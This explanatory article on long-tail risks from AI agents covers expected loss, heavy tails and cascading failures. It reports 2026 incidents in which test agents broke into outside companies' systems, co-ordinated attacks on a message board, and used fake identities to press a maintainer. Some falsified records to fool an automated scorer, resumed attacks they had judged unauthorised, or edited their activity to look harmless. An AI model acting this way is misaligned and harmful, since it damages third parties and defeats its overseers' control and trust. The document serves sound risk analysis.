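# Long-tail risks from AI agents: how to weigh improbable and unforeseen harms

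## What are long-tail risks from AI agents?

Long-tail risks from AI agents are harms that are very unlikely on any one occasion but severe enough to add substantially to the total harm. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the world, with limited human direction. Examples include a coding agent that edits and runs a company's software and a customer service agent that looks up accounts and issues refunds. Most of the mistakes agents make are small, and someone corrects them. The long tail consists of the rare, severe ones, such as a wiped database with no backup or a fault that spreads through thousands of systems in an afternoon.

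Insurers, aviation engineers and statisticians have long dealt with unlikely disasters, and much of the vocabulary of long-tail risk comes from them. Agents make the subject harder because people run so many of them, and because they may fail in ways nobody has thought of. These difficulties are separate, since a rare event can be well understood and one that nobody foresaw can turn out to happen every week.

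### AI agents, and what acting adds

The word "agent" has no settled meaning in AI research. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the field and compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI stresses that agents independently accomplish tasks on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, directs its own process and use of tools. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. In assessing risk, whether a system is called an agent matters less than what it can access and how long it runs before a person checks on it.

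*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's action space as everything the agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can contact. Permissions can turn a misunderstanding into damage. If a chatbot misreads a request for help with clearing out old files, it writes a bad answer, which the user can ignore. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks for auditors, illustrates the dangers specific to agents with the example of an agent with deletion access that reads such a request too broadly and acts on it.

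Agents also work in long chains of steps. The language model chooses each step as it goes, so an agent may take different paths on two runs of the same task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the implications of a step depend on what happened before it. Looking up a patient's record and emailing an outside contractor may each be legitimate, but emailing the contractor straight after looking up the record may be a leak. Longer tasks also create more opportunities for error. If each step has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a serious mistake, a task of 1,000 steps has about a 9.5% chance of at least one.

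The longer an agent works without stopping, the more time a mistake has to do harm before anyone notices. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped watching.

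Many agents now work alongside other agents. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves the term "agentic AI" for co-ordinated groups of agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision (*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*). Errors can grow as they pass from one agent to the next, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Agents built on the same underlying model may also fail together. When it was published in February 2026, the review found only limited evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

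Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls, the requests an agent makes to run code, send a message or take some other action. About 80% came from agents with some apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. That low rate is reassuring, but it still amounts to about 8,000 calls in one sample that might cause lasting harm. Many of them may be as minor as an email to a customer. The analysis also covered each call separately, so it could not detect harm that arises from a sequence of calls.

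### Expected loss and the shape of the tail

Expected loss is the average loss per occasion over a very long run. It equals the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by the size of its loss. Tail risk is the part of that sum that comes from unlikely but very severe outcomes.

Suppose an agent that handles refunds pays out $50 too much once in every 100 runs, and exposes the customer database once in every million runs, at a cost of $2 million. The overpayments add 50 cents to the expected loss of each run and the leak adds $2, so the leak accounts for four-fifths of the expected loss. Yet an operator who has completed 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of never having seen a leak.

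*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety measure on the same kind of product, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity when it does. The paper leaves this measure out of its overall reliability score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. That seems right, but the paper's severity scale runs only from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1.0 for a grave one. The worst violation therefore counts only four times as much as the mildest, while real losses can differ by factors of a million.

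Insurers split the sum into how often losses occur and how large each one is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI, start from a standard insurance model of this kind:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

X is the total loss over a period, N is the number of events that cause a loss, and each Z is the size of one loss. N and the Zs are random. When the size of losses does not depend on their number, the expected total is the expected number of events times the average loss. That average depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

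In a thin-tailed distribution, losses become rare very quickly as they get larger. In the simplest case that Carpenter and colleagues mention, losses follow an exponential distribution. If the average loss is then $10,000, about one loss in 22,000 exceeds $100,000, and fewer than one in 10⁴³ exceeds $1 million. Losses above $100,000 make up about 0.05% of the expected loss, so an insurer could largely ignore them.

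A heavy tail is a distribution in which very large losses are common enough for a few events to dominate the total. Suppose that a loss ten times larger is exactly ten times rarer. Losses of around $10,000 occur once in 1,000 runs, losses of around $100,000 once in 10,000 runs, and so on up to losses of around $1 billion, once in 100 million runs. Each of these six bands adds the same amount to the expected loss of a run:

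- $10,000 ÷ 1,000 = $10
- $1 billion ÷ 100 million = $10

The total expected loss is $60, and the billion-dollar band contributes as much as any other. After 100,000 runs, a company would expect to have had about a hundred losses in the bottom band and one of about $1 million, and would most likely have had none bigger. Its records would reflect roughly half of the true expected loss.

An exact balance like this is a special case. If a loss ten times larger is twenty times rarer, each band adds half as much as the band below it, so bands far out in the tail add little to the expected loss. If it is only five times rarer, each band adds twice as much as the band below, and the expected loss depends mainly on the largest possible loss. We cannot tell from the arithmetic which pattern losses from agents follow. Shared components are a reason to suspect a heavy tail, since a single flaw in a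 widely used model could cause losses in many places at once.

### Exposure

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a failure could occur, such as prompts answered or agent-hours run. A failure can be absent from testing but routine in use because exposure is much greater in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that usually refuses harmful requests, though one prompt in 100 million will probably get it to comply with one. The developers test the model on a million prompts, and users then send it ten billion.

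- Expected number of such prompts in the tests: 1 million ÷ 100 million = 0.01
- Chance that the tests contain at least one: 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ 1%
- Expected number in use: 10 billion ÷ 100 million = 100

The calculation assumes that the testers' prompts are a random sample of what users will send. Real tests can over-represent or under-represent the prompts that cause failures, and there are other problems with drawing conclusions from a clean test result. But the difference in scale alone explains the gap between 1% and a hundred failures, even if the testers are careful.

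A popular system can reach ten billion uses in roughly four days. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, and a year later OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Use of agents may be growing faster. A November 2026 entry in *Data Insights*, a series of short statistical findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that computing capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. If use kept pace with capacity, the failure rate per unit of agent work would have to fall by nearly four-fifths in that year to hold the number of failures steady.

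Other industries set safety targets as a rate of failure per unit of use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Calling a harm "very unlikely" means little without saying whether that is per prompt, per hour or per year.

### Rare is not the same as unanticipated

A rare outcome has a low probability on each occasion. An unanticipated outcome is of a kind that the people assessing the risk had not described beforehand, whatever its probability. An outcome can be rare, unanticipated or both, as these invented examples show.

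| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | A coding agent introduces a bug into the program it is editing. | Buying agents at several firms, each following its instructions, keep outbidding one another for stock that none of the firms needs. No firm's risk assessment mentions this. |
| **Rare** | An agent with deletion access over-reads an instruction and wipes a live database together with its backups. | Two agents run clean-up routines that overlap on one odd date, and each deletes the copy of a file that the other has left in place as the spare. No risk assessment mentions this. |

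The examples in the right-hand column are a little artificial, since anyone who writes one down has anticipated it. But the type is realistic enough. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* includes the risk that networks with conflicting objectives will behave in ways no agent intended. Auditors can list that general risk without knowing what the behaviour will be.

People usually discover a common but unanticipated harm soon after release, and can then count how often it occurs. If a harm is rare but anticipated, they know what to look for and lack only data on how often it occurs. Harms that are both rare and unanticipated are harder to deal with, because people are unlikely to learn of them in advance from either a checklist or ordinary experience.

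The popular term "black swan" conflates improbable events with unforeseen ones. Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, applies it to large-scale harms from AI. He uses the writer Nassim Taleb's definition, in which a black swan is an outlier that nothing in past experience pointed to, has an extreme impact, and is explained only afterwards. Kolt gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, but notes in a footnote that Taleb opposed calling it one. The disagreement is understandable because severe pandemics are infrequent, but epidemiologists had described them in detail for decades.

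### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. People face risk when they know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them, and uncertainty when they can list the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. A company that has logged a million runs of a coding agent faces risk, in this narrow sense, from ordinary bugs. Except when contrasted with uncertainty, "risk" here has its everyday meaning of possible harm.

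Loss of control is a case of uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". People have recognized this possibility since the early days of computing, but experts disagree about how probable it is. Some consider such scenarios implausible, and others think they are likely enough to deserve attention now.

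A third condition is unawareness, in which someone's list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues argue that advanced AI puts analysts in this position. They contrast it with medicine, where a regulator may not know how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how much harm it does. For AI, they write, "even the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated". They sort possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already happened. Statistics on past losses cover only the last group.

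More data of the usual kind can reduce uncertainty about questions that people have already asked. Unawareness is harder to reduce, partly because people can overlook a possibility without feeling any doubt. Someone who divides 100% of the probability among five listed outcomes may look careful and feel quite confident, but they have given a probability of zero to a sixth outcome they never considered.

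### Catastrophic and disruptive harm

Harms also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Catastrophic harm is both large and irreversible. Disruptive harm is serious but recoverable. For example, if an agent takes a retailer's website down for a day, the retailer can restore it, pay compensation and change the agent's permissions. A tactless email from an agent is irreversible but too small a harm to be catastrophic, while a very large financial loss may still be recoverable through insurance.

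Disruptive and catastrophic harms may call for different treatment. People can learn from disruptive harm by trial and error because they can still apply what they learn, and it is reasonable to weigh the expected harm from failures against the benefits of using the agent. A catastrophe may leave no chance to try again, so waiting for a track record could mean waiting until the catastrophe happens. Decision theorists disagree about whether this justifies giving a catastrophe more weight than its expected loss.

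Some familiar safeguards work only when the harm is recoverable. Operators of ordinary software rely on emergency stops and on rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that these may not be effective for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. For example, a rollback can't recover a payment that a stranger has already withdrawn, or make a secret private again after a thousand people have read it.

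Whether a firm can recover from the harm an agent does depends on the firm's preparation as well as on the agent. A firm may not survive if an agent deletes its only customer database, but it can recover in a morning if it has last night's copy on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

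## What have AI agents already done that nobody expected?

In 2026, AI agents broke into several companies' systems, used fake identities to pressure a programmer to accept malicious code, and built a message board where hundreds of them worked on an attack. No one had asked them to do any of this. Researchers had described most of these outcomes in general terms, but the developers did not foresee how their agents would bring them about, and missed or misjudged some early signs.

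### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

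Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, so some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

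The board began in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in a shared internal service that supplied software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. OpenAI had trained its models to co-operate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to settings where that tool was unavailable.

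OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On July 4, heavy agent activity brought down the package service. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, which also erased the board.
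- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By the end of the following day, agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not realise that the board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. Other people in the company had seen it almost six weeks earlier. The people responsible for responding to a danger can therefore be unaware of it even when their colleagues have seen it.

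Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of them used the main board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. The investigators had to use AI agents for much of the analysis and say these were often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than the overall scale.

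Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. It resumed after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part.

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) explained the break-in as an attempt to steal test answers. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

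The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The harm was disruptive rather than catastrophic. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and rebuild machines, but no one can undo the copying of private data.

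Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It contacted the FBI and announced the incident on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems prompted the investigation that established whose agents they were. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files on July 20, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Attribution took nine days from the first break-in. It might have taken longer if the agents had not also acted against OpenAI, because the actions that triggered the July 19 alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

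OpenAI calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. "Unexpected" fairly describes the whole sequence, but "rare" is harder to accept. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the models to persist, and agents rebuilt the board within two days of the tests resuming. The second board is not independent evidence, because the agents that built it ran on a model that had been in training while the first board existed. Still, the failure looks more common than rare under those conditions, even though the people in charge had not anticipated it.

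### Other break-ins during tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In August, the company found a batch of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

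All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic asked the models to find a flag on a fictional target's systems and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and deleted records.
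- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for software written in the Python language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms scanning new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one firm's scanner to enter that firm's live database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's systems after its assigned target shut down. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

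The research model stopped, but this offers limited reassurance. Anthropic replayed the run many times from the point where the model identified the company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Detection was also poor. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

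The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between July 25 and 28. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

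One of AISI's agents also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This resembles the start of OpenAI's message board, though on a much smaller scale.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, so no agent escaped containment. It had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A security alert about unusual data transfers exposed the activity on July 28, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from the activity but acknowledges that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

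Two more developers later confirmed similar events. A Meta model entered another company's systems during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Models from four developers had now broken into outside systems during tests, so a quirk in one company's training is probably not the whole explanation.

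### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026, caused a different kind of alarm. AI agents post and comment on it, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that seemed to be founding a religion, claiming consciousness and declaring hostility to humanity.

People were behind much of this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents acting on their own from agents under human direction. Most of the agents used software that wakes them on a regular schedule, and a person who prompts an agent disturbs that rhythm. Li traced six of the episodes that had spread most widely and found none that began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts whose irregular timing pointed to human intervention, one showed a mixed pattern, and two came from accounts with too few posts to classify.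 Timing is indirect evidence, since it cannot show what a person typed, but the security company Wiz found other reasons to doubt that the agents acted alone. *Hacking Moltbook* (Wiz, 2026) reported that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as one.

The clearest harm came from Moltbook's operators, who mistakenly left its database open, exposing agents' access tokens and about 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents left to themselves will start to plot. OpenAI's message board is much better evidence of unprompted co-ordination, because no person took part and its designers had intended to keep the agents isolated.

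### Had anyone described these events beforehand?

For each kind of event, the table shows separately whether anyone had described it in advance and whether anyone had described how it would happen.

| Case | Kind of event described? | Route described? | Precursors | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI and Hugging Face** | Yes, as cheating on tests and loss of control | Not as a whole, though some staff had seen parts of it | Many, from May onwards | Private code, data and credentials taken; accounts on four other services entered |
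| **Anthropic's four incidents** | Yes, in milder forms | No | Reckless behaviour in earlier tests | Outside systems entered; credentials and data taken |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Yes, as deception in pursuit of a goal | No | OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face | None found; a maintainer rejected the malicious code |
| **Meta and Google** | Yes, as unauthorised access | Unclear | Unclear | Four companies' systems entered |
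| **Moltbook** | Yes, in studies of simulated agent communities | Yes, since people often prompt chatbots for effect | Earlier hoaxes involving chatbots | Access tokens and email addresses exposed |

The answers in the second column depend on how broadly one defines a kind of event. OpenAI had written about agents gaming their objectives a decade earlier, citing a boat-racing agent that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. In that broad sense, the company had anticipated the Hugging Face incident. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from a US security think tank, accordingly calls the incident "a shift from theory to reality". But a general warning that agents may cheat would not have led anyone to look for messages in a package service.

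Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It had already seen milder forms of the conduct in its incidents, so it does not regard them as a new kind of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend). But its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one, which should help with the next misconfigured exercise of this type, but it expects that other gaps remain.

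### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Press coverage often called the agents rogue, as in SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Critics think this language hides human error. Developers had told the models to hack, turned off safeguards and failed to keep the models away from real systems. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes the Hugging Face break-in as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and sees the same lesson in Anthropic's first disclosure. Others suspected a publicity motive. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says OpenAI's first statement was mainly a PR announcement and only secondarily an admission of fault.

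Hutchins was responding to the July statement, which emphasized how capable the models were. OpenAI's fuller account in August is harder to read as advertising, because it reports that staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued at the time that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

Anthropic at first agreed with much of the sceptical reading. In July, it judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had made the arguably reasonable mistake of treating real systems as part of the simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September after testing it on Mythos 5.

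The company first showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the PyPI run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. Researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test about as often, in about 45% of replays. Only an outright statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

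A mistaken belief therefore cannot fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic now attributes its conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports a compatible result from simulations of AISI's test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Simulations cannot establish how often a model would do the same to a real person, but these results make it difficult to blame AISI's settings alone. AISI had found that some prompts wrongly led agents to think there was no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

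The critics have a stronger case about prevention. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been properly isolated. Opus 4.7 also went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that no one had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The results are good evidence that the July tests exaggerate the danger to an ordinary ChatGPT user, but developers also run powerful agents internally, where OpenAI had not applied the same protections.

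The agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given, by harmful means that nobody had authorised. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and no attempts to conceal anything. OpenAI's agents went further, with some putting their own tasks aside to help the group. METR also found small falsifications of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, part of an effort to fool the automated scorer. Even so, the group's purpose was to pass a test. Calling the agents "rogue" is therefore misleading if it suggests that they had plans of their own. "Misconfigured" is also misleading, because it leaves out what the agents did once they had access, and because OpenAI's agents had to get past existing controls.

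### What a handful of cases can show

These incidents prove that agents can do such things without anyone directing them to. They say very little about how often it happens, as the available fractions show:

- AISI: 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%
- Mythos 5 alone in AISI's test: 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)
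- Anthropic's first review: 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500
- Anthropic's wider search: 7 runs among roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million

The highest of these figures is more than ten million times the lowest, mostly because they count different things. AISI's runs all used one difficult challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic's wider search included many transcripts in which an agent had no opportunity to attack anyone. None of the four figures measures how often agents fail in ordinary use.

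The known cases are also limited to those that someone found and disclosed. The Hugging Face incident became public because the victim noticed it, and most of the others because a developer went looking afterwards and published what it found. Platformer called the Hugging Face attack the first publicly known case of its kind. That was true in July, although Anthropic's break-in had happened in January and nobody had found it yet. Companies that have not searched their records may have other cases in them, and a company that searches carefully will appear to have a worse problem than one that does not. To calculate a usable failure rate, researchers would need to count both failures and opportunities for failure in the same set of runs, chosen before anyone knew which had gone wrong.

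## How could a small agent failure grow into a catastrophe?

Most mistakes by a single agent do little harm. A mistake can become a catastrophe if many agents make it at once, if other agents build on it, if agents keep reacting to one another, or if the damage spreads faster than people can stop it. People who study power grids, nuclear reactors and stock markets know these patterns well, and some of their findings apply to AI agents.

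### Many copies with the same flaw

Common-cause failure is the failure of many systems at once because they share a component, a flaw or a trigger. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. On average, one agent will fail each day. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day at least once in a year is about 1 in 25,000. The chance that all 1,000 fail by coincidence on any given day is one in 10³⁰⁰⁰.

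We can now add a shared trigger, such as a faulty model update, that makes every agent fail and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring on any day.

- Expected failures per day: 1 + (1,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 1.1
- Chance of total failure within a year: 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵ ≈ 3.6%

The average hardly changes, but the chance of total failure in a given year rises from almost zero to about 1 in 28. The company is unlikely to learn this from its records, because in more than 96% of years the trigger doesn't occur and the logs look the same as they would if it didn't exist.

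There are good reasons to expect agents to share flaws. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that only a few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, so many agents will probably run on a small number of them. The study acknowledges that new developers with cheaper models could reduce this concentration. Developers also train on overlapping data, so models from different companies may share weaknesses. These arguments are based on how the industry works rather than on observed failures.

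### Errors that pass from agent to agent

An agent that uses another agent's output may repeat that agent's mistakes. Hammond and colleagues tested a simple version of this with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each article, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the article repeatedly in different styles, such as humorously or for teenagers. GPT-3.5 answered about 96% of the questions correctly at first but under 60% by the eighth rewrite, losing roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step. Newer models would probably lose less, and an agent that could consult the original article might lose very little.

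In a network, one agent can pass an error to several others. What matters then is how many further failures each failure causes on average, which we can call r. If r is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − r) failures in total, including itself:

- r = 0.5: 2 failures
- r = 0.9: 10 failures
- r = 0.99: 100 failures

If r is above 1, failures can multiply until no agents are left to affect. Adding connections between agents may therefore seem harmless for a long time and then suddenly become dangerous. Hammond and colleagues call such abrupt changes phase transitions.

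The clearest demonstrations of runaway spread involve an attacker. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image led agents to pass on harmful instructions during routine exchanges, in networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed for the instructions to spread grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. Also in 2024, Lee and Tiwari found that malicious text could copy itself from one agent to the next.

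Ordinary errors should usually spread less easily than attacks, because nobody has designed them to spread. But OpenAI's agents took up one another's messages without any attacker, so spread can happen by accident. Researchers know little about how often it does. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, lists as an open problem the question of when interactions between agents amplify or dampen errors.

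Some mathematical guarantees exist for simple chains of agents. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) divides a total allowance for risk among the agents in a chain. If five agents each have at most a 0.2% chance of exceeding a loss limit, the chance that at least one exceeds it is at most 1%, even if their failures are related. The proof that the method finds a nearly optimal chain assumes independent losses, although the method worked despite some correlation in tests on video-game-like tasks. The method also treats a chain's loss as the largest loss by any one agent, so it would miss a disaster made of many moderate losses.

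### Feedback and speed

A feedback loop forms when agents respond to conditions that their own actions help to create. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a hypothetical one in 2028 in which every agent does what its owner wanted. A bug takes down a major internet provider, and its customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud companies mistake the rush for an attack and lock out new customers. Firms switch to their own machines, which raises demand for electricity, and agents at the power companies respond with rolling blackouts.

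The story is fiction, and it requires each step to lead to the next without anyone intervening. But the weakness in it is realistic, because one company's backup plan can overload another company. Testing any one of these agents on its own might reveal nothing wrong.

Speed makes all of this worse, because the damage depends on how much agents do before someone stops them. If an agent mistakenly pays out a $50 refund every second, and staff take 20 minutes to notice and shut it down, the company loses $60,000. If 1,000 copies have the same fault, it loses $60 million.

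### The 2010 flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US stock markets plunged and recovered in about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010). Hammond and colleagues put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion.

Staff from two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), conducted the official inquiry, whose documents appear under the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its account of the sequence:

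- **2:32 p.m.:** A mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
- **2:32 to 2:45:** High-frequency traders, whose programs trade at very high speed, were among the first buyers. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts as prices fell rapidly.
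- **2:45:28:** Outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33:** Trading resumed, and the E-mini price steadied and then began to recover.
- **2:40 to 3:00:** In more than 300 other securities, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
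- **3:08:** The E-mini was almost back to its earlier price, and most other securities had recovered.

Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. Trading volume per minute was nearly eight times higher than earlier in the day. The fund's program sold in proportion to volume, so a surge of trading among other firms would have made it sell faster.

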